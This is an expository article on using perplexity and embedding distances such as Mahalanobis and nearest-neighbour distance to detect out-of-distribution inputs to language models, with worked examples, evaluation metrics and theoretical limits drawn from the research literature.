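# Perplexity and Embedding Distance as Signals of Novel Input to Language Models

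## What perplexity and embedding distance measure

Perplexity and embedding distance estimate how unfamiliar a text is to a language model, the kind of text-predicting program used in chatbots and machine translation. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the text. Embedding distance measures how far the model's internal representation of the text is from its representations of familiar texts. Engineers compute these scores because models can produce confident nonsense on inputs unlike their training data, and a warning beforehand would let the system abstain or call in a person. Researchers call detecting such inputs out-of-distribution detection. A text is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source of data than the texts used to fit the model or the detector, and in-distribution otherwise.

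Suppose a model receives a news agency report that a meteorite has struck a national parliament during a debate. No such event has ever happened, but the report is well written. It has a dateline, a provisional death toll, a statement from the interior minister and a paragraph on road closures, and most of it could have come from last year's coverage of a gas explosion with a noun or two changed. A monitor attached to the model has access only to the text and the model's processing of it. From that processing, it can take a probability for each word and, at each layer of the network, a long list of numbers for each word. Experiments are needed to find out whether any score built from these would rise on such a report, and how small a change of source the scores can detect. Both depend on how the scores work.

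### Perplexity

A language model operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), gives the example of a sentence that begins "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". The next word is likely to be "blue" or "clear" and very unlikely to be "refrigerator". The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it.

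Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, token by token, from the patterns in the training data, so a text can have low perplexity even if it has never occurred before. Jurafsky and Martin point out that even the entire web is too small to yield reliable counts of whole sentences, because people invent new ones all the time. Most sentences of any length in tomorrow's newspaper will never have been written before, and a detector that flagged all of them would be useless.

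The product of the probabilities shrinks as a text gets longer, so perplexity uses an average of logarithms instead:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/T) × [ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁) ] )

Here T is the number of tokens, and p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. Take the words "said on Monday that", following "The mayor", and suppose that each word is one token and that the model assigns these invented probabilities:

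| Token | Probability | Negative log |
|---|---|---|
| said | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| on | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Monday | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| that | 0.8 | 0.223 |

The negative logs sum to 4.605. Their average is 1.151, and the exponential of that is the perplexity, 3.16. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among three tokens at each step. If "Neptune" replaces "Monday", with a probability of 0.00001, and the other three probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises tenfold, to 31.6. But if the same substitution happens once in a 400-token article that otherwise averages 3.16, the article's perplexity rises only to 3.24. Averaging makes texts of different lengths comparable, but in a long text it also dilutes the effect of a single improbable word. In the meteorite report, the word "meteorite" may well be improbable where it first appears, but it is much less so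 the second and third times, because the model then conditions on text that already contains it.

A text's perplexity depends on the model and the measuring procedure. Models split text into tokens differently, so their per-token averages are taken over different units. Perplexity also depends on how much preceding text the model is given. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives an example using OpenAI's GPT-2, which can process at most 1,024 tokens at once. GPT-2 had a perplexity of 19.44 on a set of Wikipedia articles cut into separate blocks of that length. Its perplexity on the same articles fell to 16.44 when the blocks overlapped so that nearly every scored token had at least 512 tokens of context before it. A threshold tuned with one procedure is therefore unreliable with another.

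Studies also differ in whether they score the input or the output. Input perplexity measures how hard it is for the model to predict the text it receives, while output perplexity measures how hard it is for the model to predict the text it generates in reply. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, used input perplexity. They trained GPT-2 further on the familiar data and then scored incoming texts with it. (Their formula lacks the minus sign, so their score is one divided by the perplexity, and a low value counts as novel.) Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested output perplexity on models that summarise and translate, and found it a poor detector. Output perplexity is calculated from the average of log p(y_t | y₁, …, y_t₋₁, x), where y is the generated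 text and x is the input. It is low whenever the model writes fluently and confidently, and a summariser may do that with the meteorite report because the report's opening sentence is already most of a summary.

### Hidden states and distances

The network computes a vector for every token at every layer as it turns input tokens into next-token probabilities. These vectors, called hidden states or embeddings, typically contain hundreds or thousands of numbers each. Training shapes them to carry the information the model needs for prediction, and texts that are similar in ways relevant to prediction tend to have vectors that are close together.

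To compare whole texts, a monitor needs one vector per text, usually an average of the token vectors. Ren and colleagues averaged the hidden states h₁, …, h_L of the L input tokens at the last layer of the part of the network that processes the input, which gave an input embedding z = (1/L) × (h₁ + … + h_L). They did the same for the generated tokens to get an output embedding.

Averaging a text's token embeddings can discard what makes the text unusual. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a toy example that has two tokens per text and two numbers per token. The familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), while the strange texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No token of a strange text is near a token of a familiar one, but both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can separate them. The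 paper's method replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns the weights from the familiar texts.

The next step is to describe where familiar texts lie. The monitor's designers run a large sample through the model, 10,000 BBC news articles in the summarisation experiments of Ren and colleagues, and compute the mean μ of the resulting embeddings and their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much the embeddings vary in each direction and how those variations go together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding z is then

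MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Many papers omit the word "squared". Squaring a distance does not change which of two texts is farther away, so the omission does not affect rankings.

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales the offset from the mean. When the directions of variation line up with the axes, the formula reduces to a sum over the axes of the squared offset divided by the variance. Suppose there are two axes, the mean is (0, 0), and familiar texts have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The sum is 10²/100 = 1 for the point (10, 0) and 5²/1 = 25 for the point (0, 5). The second point is nearer to the mean in ordinary distance, at 5 units rather than 10. But familiar texts often stray 10 units along the first axis, which is one standard deviation, and hardly ever stray 5 units along the second, which is five standard deviations.

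If familiar embeddings follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, half the squared Mahalanobis distance equals the negative log of the probability density at z, up to a constant. In the example, the density at (10, 0) is about 160,000 times that at (0, 5). Mahalanobis distance therefore measures how improbable a summary of the model's internal state is, much as perplexity measures how improbable the sequence of tokens is. The two can disagree because the summary loses most of the information about wording, and the token probabilities are calculated without using the position of the average vector.

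Real embeddings have far more than two directions, and the sum runs over all of them. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, looked at what this does in an image classifier with similar-looking but unfamiliar images. Only the 120 directions of greatest variance separated the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. The remaining directions added about the same amount to every image's total, and added so much that they obscured the difference. Their remedy was relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts a second distance:

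RMD(z) = MD(z) − MD₀(z)

For language models, MD₀ is the distance to a broad background corpus, such as a large sample of web pages. Suppose the background in the two-dimensional example has the same mean as the familiar data, with variances of 100 and 25. The point (30, 0) has a fairly high plain distance of 9, but its relative distance is 9 − 9 = 0 because text in general varies just as much along the first axis. The point (0, 5) has a relative distance of 25 − 1 = 24. A negative relative distance indicates that a text is closer to the familiar data than to text in general.

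Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the new embedding to the closest familiar one, or to the tenth or fiftieth closest if the designers want to keep one stray match from deciding the result. Because it doesn't use the mean, it helps when familiar texts form separate clusters. If a monitor's reference set is half sports reports and half company results, the overall mean falls in the empty gap between them. A text in that gap has a low Mahalanobis distance and so looks ordinary, but its nearest-neighbour distance is high. Using nearest-neighbour distance requires the monitor to store and search the reference embeddings.

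Cosine distance compares only the directions of two vectors. It is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so (1, 0) and (10, 0) are at distance 0, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at distance 1. It is quick to compute and common in text search. Unlike Mahalanobis distance, it does not account for how much familiar texts vary along each axis.

Each of these distances requires someone to choose a reference set. The choice is easy for a summariser trained on BBC articles, but not for a general-purpose model. Hofmann and colleagues note that developers keep the training data private, that the data is so broad that little text is obviously outside it, and that training in several phases makes it unclear which distribution should count as "in". Perplexity avoids the choice because its reference is whatever the model learned from, but this also means that nobody can adjust the reference.

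### Kinds of shift and measures of success

Researchers describe a change of source as a near or far shift, depending on its size. Ren and colleagues treated news from CNN and the *Daily Mail* as a near shift from BBC news, and casual dialogues and Reddit stories as far shifts. They supported this ordering with counts of shared word sequences, but the boundary between near and far is a matter of judgement. Even a near shift can cause problems. When they gave the BBC-trained summariser articles from CNN, a common failure was the output "All images are copyrighted".

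Shifts in input can also be classified by what has changed. Arora and colleagues divide a text's features into semantic features, which are relevant to the task, and background features, which are not. The task assigns each text a label, such as "positive" or "negative" for a review, and only the semantic features vary in distribution with the label. For a system that judges whether a review is favourable, moving from film reviews to book reviews is mainly a background shift, since "best" and "beautifully" mean the same in both while "book" replaces "movie". A flight-booking system that gets a request for meal vouchers faces a semantic shift, because none of its labels fits. Research on images makes nearly the same distinction. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes covariate shift as a change in the inputs while the set of possible labels stays the same,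 and semantic shift as the appearance of new classes for which the system should not make a prediction.

Whether a shift is semantic or background depends on the task. The difference between "movie" and "book" would be semantic for a program that sorts reviews by product. A language model trained only to predict text has no labels, so someone must supply a task before the distinction applies. The meteorite report involves little of either shift for a program that sorts news by topic, because it goes under "disasters". For a program that picks an emergency procedure from a fixed list, none of which covers the case, the report is a semantic shift with hardly any background shift. Perplexity is sensitive to all features of the text, as Arora and colleagues stress, and gives no special weight to those that matter to the task. A change of style that is irrelevant to the task can therefore raise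 perplexity more than a change of substance that is relevant.

The most common measure of a detector's success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution text scores as more novel than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Suppose three in-distribution texts have perplexities of 10, 14 and 20, and three out-of-distribution texts have perplexities of 12, 25 and 30. The out-of-distribution text scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.0. A value well under 0.5 means that the score tends to rate out-of-distribution texts as more familiar than in-distribution ones.

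A monitor in use also needs a threshold, which the AUROC does not provide. A common rule is to set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary texts pass. The FPR95 is then the share of out-of-distribution texts that also pass, so lower is better. A detector can have a fairly high AUROC and still miss most novel texts. When Hofmann and colleagues tested Mahalanobis distance on the inputs of a BBC-trained summariser, with articles from 38 other news publications as the novel texts, the AUROC was 0.86, but 64% of the novel articles passed. The rule also flags 5% of ordinary texts by design, which would mean 50,000 false alarms per million ordinary texts. Conventions vary between papers. Arora and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of out-of-distribution texts and report the share of ordinary texts that are also flagged.

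### Four things called novelty

All these measures require someone to decide first which test texts are novel, and the literature has no settled way to do this. Farquhar and Gal argue in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not* that researchers use "out-of-distribution" ambiguously, so progress on one kind of unfamiliar data can be mistaken for progress on all of them. For texts, "novelty" can mean at least four things.

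An input may have unfamiliar wording, such as rare names, dialect, or misread letters from a scanned page. It may come from an unfamiliar domain, as when a news summariser receives a recipe. It may report an unprecedented event, however it is worded. It may also be an input on which the model will err. Each of these can easily occur without the others. For example, a routine football result in heavy dialect is unfamiliar only in its wording, and a model may wrongly answer a plain question about a well-known subject even if the question is phrased like thousands of others.

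The difference between an unfamiliar input and an erroneous output has received the most attention. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output is correct, and argue that a safety monitor should flag whatever falls outside that scope, however familiar it looks. In their example, one level of artificial brightening reduced a photograph classifier's accuracy by about 13 percentage points, but it still labelled more than 80% of the brightened images correctly. Rejecting all of these images as out-of-distribution would discard mostly correct answers, while accepting everything that resembles the training data would let through familiar-looking images that the classifier gets wrong. The argument also applies to text, but is harder to put into practice there because a summary or an essay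 is seldom simply right or wrong.

Whether an event is unprecedented depends on the world, but a monitor has only the text. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2020) distinguish the two kinds of novelty in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. A state of the world is a world novelty if it differs by more than some threshold from every state in past experience. It is an observation novelty if what reaches the system differs by more than some threshold from past observations. A world novelty that produces no observation novelty is "imperceptible". An old situation that looks new, perhaps because of a transmission glitch, is "faux" novelty, and the football result in dialect is a fair textual example. Novelty can also be harmless in this framework. The researchers changed the strength of gravity in a simulation where a program balances a pole on a moving cart, without giving the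 program the new value, and within reasonable limits it balanced the pole as well as before.

Whether the meteorite report is imperceptible in this sense depends on the measure of difference, which the framework leaves open for each task. The report is unlike anything in the archive if the measure compares the facts stated in the texts, but it may fall well within the range of accounts of explosions and collapsed buildings if the measure compares average embeddings or average token probabilities.

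Each score comes closest to a different sense of novelty. *Crossing Boundaries* (2025), a study of cultural novelty in recipes, lists several senses used in research: an item may be unlike the prototype of its field, unlike every other item observed, a new combination of features, or richer in information for the observer. Mahalanobis distance fits the prototype sense because it is measured from a mean. Nearest-neighbour distance fits the comparison with every other item. Perplexity fits the information sense, because information theory defines the information a token carries as the negative log of its probability. None of these scores directly measures new combinations of familiar parts, such as a meteorite and a parliament, but a combination can raise perplexity indirectly if the model assigns the second part a low probability after the first.

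A score may therefore track one kind of novelty and miss others. Experiments on images have shown a similar pattern. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and Mitliagkas (2023) sorted distribution shifts into five types and tested recent detectors on each. The detectors did well on objects from classes absent from the training set, the type most research had targeted, but were inconsistent on the other four. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that neither distance from familiar features nor uncertainty about the right label measures whether an input comes from a different distribution, and that no tuning can change this.

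Whether a monitor should flag the meteorite report depends on the monitor's purpose. If the model summarises the report correctly, a monitor meant to stop errors should let it pass, but one meant to alert a newsroom or a ministry to unprecedented events should flag it at once. The report's perplexity and embedding distance are the same in both cases.

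## What theory says these scores can and cannot detect

Perplexity seems a natural test for novelty, because a model that has learned one kind of text well ought to give low probability to every other kind. An identity from information theory shows why it may not. Let p be the model and q the source of the incoming texts. The average negative log-likelihood of those texts is

E over x from q of [ −log p(x) ] = H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

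H(q) is the entropy of the source, which measures how unpredictable its texts are even to someone who knows the source perfectly. KL(q ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average increase in log loss from predicting those texts with p instead of q, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. Detecting novelty requires the divergence, but log-perplexity gives only the sum of the two terms, averaged over tokens. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021) point out in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* that a new source with low enough entropy can therefore score as more familiar than the training data, even if the model of the training data is perfect.

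### Predictable sources look familiar

Suppose the training data are tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and the model has learned this exactly. With logarithms to base 2, costs come out in bits per toss:

| Source of the tosses | Entropy | Divergence from the model | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90% coin itself | 0.469 | 0 | 0.469 |
| All heads | 0 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
| A fair coin | 1 | 0.737 | 1.737 |
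| All tails | 0 | 3.322 | 3.322 |

The score detects the fair coin and the all-tails source but misses the all-heads source. The all-heads source's average surprisal is less than a third of that of the biased coin's own tosses, so the monitor rates it as extremely familiar. In runs of 100 tosses, 100 heads is the most probable single sequence, yet the biased coin produces it only about three times in 100,000 runs. The AUROC for detecting the all-heads source is therefore almost 0, far worse than guessing.

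The identity concerns averages, so a score that fails on average could still rank most individual pairs correctly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show when this cannot happen. If the average log-likelihood of the new source exceeds that of the familiar one by μ, and the variances of the two log-likelihoods sum to σ², then a random item from the new source scores as more familiar than a random item from the familiar source with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². For the all-heads source and runs of n tosses, this bound is 1 − 9/n, so the wrong ranking becomes nearly certain for long runs.

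The same can happen with text that follows a template. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's surprisal averages 4 bits per token on ordinary news, and that agency reports of disasters, being formulaic, have an entropy of only 3. A 400-token report on that template could then contain 400 extra bits of surprisal before its perplexity exceeded that of the average article. A word with a probability of one in a million has a surprisal of about 20 bits, so the report could contain twenty such words, "meteorite" among them, and still have an average perplexity.

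### The likelihood paradox in images

Researchers first found this problem in image models. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained three kinds of model that assign likelihoods to images on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of dogs, trucks, horses and other common objects. All three gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset than to images like those they were trained on. Models trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing.

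Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that the failure occurs in only one direction, with the simpler dataset getting the higher likelihood. Images of a single colour also score very highly. The entropy term predicts both results, but they did not measure how much of the effect comes from entropy and how much from divergence, because entropy is hard to estimate for such high-dimensional data.

An older explanation is that the most probable single outcome can be very unusual. For the biased coin, a particular run of 100 tosses with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable than 100 heads, but there are some 17 trillion such runs, so the coin often produces one of them. Information theorists use the term "typical set" for the sequences whose average surprisal per toss is close to the entropy. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick,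 Matsukawa and colleagues proposed flagging any input whose likelihood is far from the usual value in either direction. This test catches the all-heads source because its surprisal of 0.152 bits per toss is far from the entropy of 0.469. It also detected foreign images in several cases where likelihood alone had failed. Applied to text, it would flag unusually low perplexity as well as unusually high perplexity.

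But a text can be novel and still have an ordinary likelihood. If each run from the 90% coin is rearranged so that all the heads come first, anyone looking at a few of the runs would notice the pattern. The model's likelihood depends only on the number of tails, however, so each rearranged run has the same likelihood as the original, and both plain likelihood and the typicality test do no better than chance at telling them apart.

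This is a special case of a general result. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that for essentially any score computed from a single input, there is a different source that the score cannot distinguish from the familiar one. This holds even if the score uses perfect knowledge of the familiar distribution, because a score reduces a many-dimensional input to one number, and two sources can differ only in what that number leaves out. A detector can therefore be judged only against the particular novel sources it is meant to detect.

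### A bad model or a bad question?

Zhang and colleagues reject typicality as an explanation for the house numbers because it assumes that house numbers are possible but very rare draws from the distribution behind CIFAR-10. They find it more plausible that the distribution would never produce one, in which case the correct likelihood is zero and the models have estimated it wrongly.

A model can assign higher probability to foreign items than to familiar ones and still do very well on the usual tests. In the paper's example, the familiar distribution consists of a million equally likely items, and the foreign distribution consists of 10,000 different items. Suppose a model moves 1% of its probability from the familiar items to the foreign ones, spread evenly. Each familiar item then has a probability of 0.99 in a million, and each foreign item has a probability of 1 in a million, so every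 foreign item is more likely than every familiar one. Yet the average negative log-likelihood of familiar items rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8256. With 100 foreign items, a smaller shift is enough, and the average rises only to 13.8156. Tests on held-out data would not reveal such a small difference, and the model would rarely generate a foreign item.

*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) had already attributed the problem to poorly specified models, using an even simpler example. In that example, a single bell curve is fitted by maximum likelihood to data it cannot describe properly. The curve peaks at zero, a value that hardly ever occurs in the data.

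If misestimation is the cause, better training should help, and there is some evidence that it does. Zhang and colleagues trained an image model with an added penalty on the likelihood of foreign images, and it could still assign high likelihoods to familiar ones. So the same kind of model can avoid the paradox, but ordinary training fails to find that solution. However, *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) reports that a generalised typicality test works well under the evaluation settings of earlier studies, and concludes that failures of plain likelihood are not unequivocal evidence of a miscalibrated model. Zhang and colleagues reply that a typicality test may work because it compensates for the model's error. If the model wrongly gives foreign images unusually high likelihoods, flagging unusually high likelihoods will catch them, whatever the true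 distribution is.

For continuous data, likelihood is a density, which depends on the scale of measurement. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the points 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If someone records x² instead, the first point has nine times the density of the second, although the measured objects are the same. In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, Le Lan and Dinh (2020) prove that a suitable change of scale can produce practically any ranking of points by density. It can even swap the densities of an ordinary point and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution.

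One of their illustrations is an image made almost entirely of near-black pixels, with a few white ones. A perfect density model flags only a particular shade of dark grey as anomalous, although most viewers would pick the white pixels. The white pixels all fall within a tiny range of colour values, so their density is as high as that of the black pixels.

Zhang and colleagues observe that a point with zero density has zero density on every scale, so Le Lan and Dinh's argument about changes of scale does not affect truly impossible inputs. Le Lan and Dinh respond that even the slightest random noise in the pixels gives every image a density above zero, and that nobody knows whether anomalies in general are impossible or merely rare.

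The proof about scales does not carry over directly to text, because text is made of discrete tokens, which have probabilities rather than densities. Le Lan and Dinh argue that a similar problem remains, because someone has to decide which texts count as the same. The choice of tokens, word forms or even language changes the probabilities. This matters a good deal for news, because a language model assigns probabilities to wordings, and an event's probability is the sum over all the wordings that could report it. Suppose that one text in a thousand reports a certain common event, in any of a million equally likely wordings. Each wording then has a probability of one in a billion. If an event a thousand times rarer has only a hundred equally likely stock wordings, each has a probability of one in a hundred million, so a given report of the rarer event is ten times as probable as a given report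 of the common one.

Better estimation would not remove this difficulty. It could lower the likelihood of texts that no newspaper would print, the textual equivalent of the house numbers. The meteorite report, however, is rare but possible, because any newspaper would print it if a meteorite struck a parliament. Zhang and colleagues prove that no test can separate two sources without error when both can produce some of the same items.

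### Subtracting a background model

If entropy is the problem, a second model can help to cancel it. The monitor computes the likelihood of each text under the model p of familiar text and also under a background model r, and scores the text by

log r(x) − log p(x)

The average of this score over texts from q is KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q ‖ r). The entropy H(q) cancels because it appears in both average log-likelihoods. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem attribute the good experimental results of such likelihood ratios to this cancellation.

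The result then depends on the background r. If r is a fair coin, it assigns 1 bit to every toss, so subtracting it doesn't change the ranking, and 100 heads still score as more familiar than an ordinary run. An ideal file compressor is a better choice because it adapts to its input. On long runs, its code length per toss approaches the entropy of the source. The 90% coin then scores 0.469 − 0.469 = 0, the all-heads source scores 0.152 − 0 = 0.152, and the fair coin scores 1.737 − 1 = 0.737, which is the right order. The compressor also catches the rearranged runs, with all their heads first. It needs to store little more than the number of heads, so their score is close to 0.469.

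The backgrounds used in practice are cruder. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem list three from the image literature: a model trained on randomly perturbed copies of the familiar data, a model trained on millions of unrelated images, and a standard image compressor such as PNG. They say the method works if the background fits the new source about as well as it fits the familiar one, or better. A background that fits the new source badly subtracts too much, so the score no longer reflects the novelty. Le Lan and Dinh describe the background as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. They consider this an advantage, because plain likelihood is the same method with an unstated guess that anomalies are spread evenly over all possible inputs. A likelihood ratio is the best possible test when the guess is right, but otherwise another score may do better.

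For text, the obvious pair is a general language model and a copy trained further on one newspaper. Such a ratio should be good at detecting articles from other publishers, but it is much less suited to detecting unprecedented events. Suppose the first "meteorite" in the report has a probability of one in 200,000 under the general model and one in 100,000 under the newspaper model. The word then contributes −0.69 to the score, which makes the report look slightly more like the newspaper's usual output. Both models give the word a low probability because the event is unusual, and that effect cancels in the ratio along with the entropy. For a general-purpose model, there is also no obviously broader model to use as the background.

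### What distances assume

Mahalanobis distance doesn't use token probabilities, but it models familiar embeddings as a Gaussian, so a paradox similar to that of the all-heads run applies. In D dimensions, the squared distance of an ordinary point from the mean averages D, and hardly any points lie near the mean. A text whose embedding fell exactly on the mean would score zero, the most familiar score possible, even though almost no ordinary text has such an embedding.

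Small shifts are hard to detect in high-dimensional embeddings because the distance sums variation across every dimension. Suppose embeddings have 2,000 independent dimensions, each with a variance of 1, and a new source is shifted by 8 units along one of them. A monitor that used only that dimension would separate the two sources almost perfectly. Squared Mahalanobis distance averages 2,000 for familiar points, with a standard deviation of about 63, and 2,064 for shifted points. Its AUROC is about 0.76, even with the true mean and covariance.

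In practice, designers have to estimate the mean and covariance from a sample, and a covariance matrix for 2,000 dimensions has about two million separate entries. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) simulated this case in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*. After they fitted a Gaussian to 5,000 points, new points from the same distribution lay much farther from the fitted model than the points used to fit it. Novel points had to exceed an unsquared distance of about 62 to stand out, while the typical distance from the true mean is only about 45. When 20,000 points were used for fitting, the limit fell to 50.

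In the reported results, a Gaussian fitted to 5,000 points could not distinguish familiar data from data shifted by 8 units, but one fitted to 50,000 points separated them much better. A shift of 32 units was detectable regardless of the estimation error. Estimation error is therefore one reason Mahalanobis distance can look excellent on large shifts and poor on small ones.

Two further simulations by Maciejewski and colleagues qualify the result. When the familiar dimensions were correlated and the new source broke the correlations, detection improved sharply, so performance depends on the kind of shift as well as its size. Local outlier factor, which compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours, worked better with small samples. With 2,000 dimensions and two familiar clusters of 1,000 points each, it had an AUROC above 0.8, while Mahalanobis distance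 was at chance. All of these simulations used Gaussian data, which suit Mahalanobis distance unusually well, and embeddings of real texts may not be Gaussian.

Studies of real embeddings show that distance detects novel input better with some networks than with others, though most of this work concerns vision models. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, applied the same Mahalanobis distance to a dozen image networks and averaged the results over five sets of out-of-distribution images. The FPR95 ranged from about 25% to 46% across networks, and a network's classification accuracy was a poor predictor of its FPR95.

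The useful directions also differed between networks. In some, a few high-variance directions accounted for most of the detection. In one, the best detection came mainly from low-variance directions, which Mahalanobis distance weights heavily. Ren, Fort and colleagues found the opposite in the classifier that led them to propose relative Mahalanobis distance. Janiak and colleagues could predict much of the variation from two properties of the familiar data: how many directions the embeddings vary in locally, and how quickly the variance within each class falls off from one direction to the next. When they then rescaled the length of every embedding by an amount chosen from familiar data alone, the average FPR95 fell modestly, from 37.2% to 35.3%.

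A larger gain would require knowing in advance which directions matter. Li and colleagues tested this by restricting Mahalanobis distance to the directions that best revealed a given set of foreign images. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average across four image networks. But the directions that worked best for one foreign set made detection worse on others, so a designer can't choose them without knowing what the novel inputs will look like.

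### What averaging hides

One might hope that a better covariance matrix would separate the toy texts of the first section, where familiar tokens near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same average as strange ones near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Hofmann and colleagues show why it cannot, by writing the squared distance as a sum over directions:

MD = Σⱼ (wⱼ·z̄ − wⱼ·μ)²

Here z̄ is the text's average embedding, μ is the mean of the familiar averages, and the vectors wⱼ encode the inverse covariance matrix. The formula depends on the text only through z̄, so every term is the same for two texts with the same average, whatever the vectors wⱼ are.

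The proposed remedy, attention pooling, computes a separate average for each direction and gives more weight to tokens that resemble a learned vector w. In the toy example, suppose w is (1, 1) and weights fall steeply with squared distance from it. A familiar text has one token at distance 0 and another at squared distance 8, so nearly all the weight goes to the first and the pooled embedding is about (1, 1). In a strange text, both tokens are at squared distance 4, so they get equal weight and the pooled embedding is (0, 0), which is easy to tell apart from that of a familiar text. With equal weights for all tokens, the method reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Attention pooling also beat plain averaging on real summarisation inputs.

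Attention pooling can only recover differences that exist in the token embeddings. If the embedding of "meteorite" is much like the one "explosion" would have in its place, no way of combining the token embeddings will recover the difference. Even if the two embeddings are very different, a plain average over 400 tokens keeps only one four-hundredth of the difference, unless the embeddings of other tokens change too. Those of later tokens may well change, since each depends on the text before it, but theory does not predict by how much.

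### Does distance answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object to judging novelty from a classifier's features or uncertainty, because neither shows whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. A classifier can be unsure about an ambiguous photograph from the training distribution, and can also extract familiar features from a photograph outside it and label it confidently.

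Their simplest demonstration is a network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart and then shown dogs. The network never had to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so the features of the two overlap heavily. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above guessing. No distance measure can recover information the network has discarded. To find out how much of this kind of failure is unavoidable, they also trained a simple linear classifier directly on the features of both familiar and foreign images, an advantage no real monitor has. On difficult sets it still could not separate the two cleanly.

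This objection differs from the one Guérin, Delmas and colleagues raise about errors, because a perfect detector of foreign sources would answer this objection but not theirs. Hofmann and colleagues also separate the two aims, treating the detection of untruthful answers as a related field with a different goal.

The best defense of embedding distance is that it can be useful in a monitor without measuring exactly the right thing, as long as it tends to rise on the shifts that actually occur. Zhang and colleagues proved that every score fails to detect some sources, so such failures alone cannot disqualify a method. The example of the dogs also depends on a narrow training task. Training a language model to predict every token of very varied text encourages it to retain many distinctions that a three-way classifier can discard. Janiak and colleagues found that the success of Mahalanobis distance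 varies with measurable properties of the familiar data, which suggests that designers can sometimes tell in advance where it will work.

This reply is fairly strong for changes of publisher, genre or topic, because these affect many words and so affect prediction. It is weaker for unprecedented events. To predict the next token of the meteorite report, a model needs to represent that a disaster has happened, that there are casualties and that an official is speaking. Whether anything like it has happened before may matter for only a few tokens. Li and colleagues also argue that larger models, more data and generative models do not remove the mismatch, although their experiments on features all use images.

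### Low perplexity on a wrong answer

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about the link between perplexity and error, using a task in which a model must copy a string of zeros and ones. The theorem applies to decoder-only Transformers, the standard design for language models, if their method of encoding token positions meets a technical condition. Most methods in common use meet it. The theorem also assumes that the model always outputs its most probable token.

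Suppose such a model can copy every opening stretch of some infinite string, always giving the correct bit a probability above one half by at least some fixed margin. They prove that for every sufficiently long stretch, there is another string of the same length that the model copies wrongly, even though the perplexities of the two correct copies are arbitrarily close. If the model copies the first string with certainty, the perplexity on the second approaches 1, the lowest possible value.

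The proof builds on an earlier theorem that the output probabilities of these models hardly change when a small enough fraction of a long input changes. If one bit of a very long string is flipped, the model still produces the original string, which is now wrong in one place. The loss at that position is large, but averaging divides it by the length of the string. If the model gives the correct bit a probability of one in a billion, the loss there is 20.7 in natural logarithms. Averaged over 10,000 bits, it adds about 0.002, which raises a perplexity of 1 to 1.002. The mistake is also hard to correct through training, because there is almost no average loss left to reduce.

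Veličković and colleagues checked this with a small Transformer trained only on copying and with Gemma 3 4B, an openly available language model from Google. They compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, their perplexities converged, while the probability of copying the final one fell sharply. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes predicted an early end to its answer.

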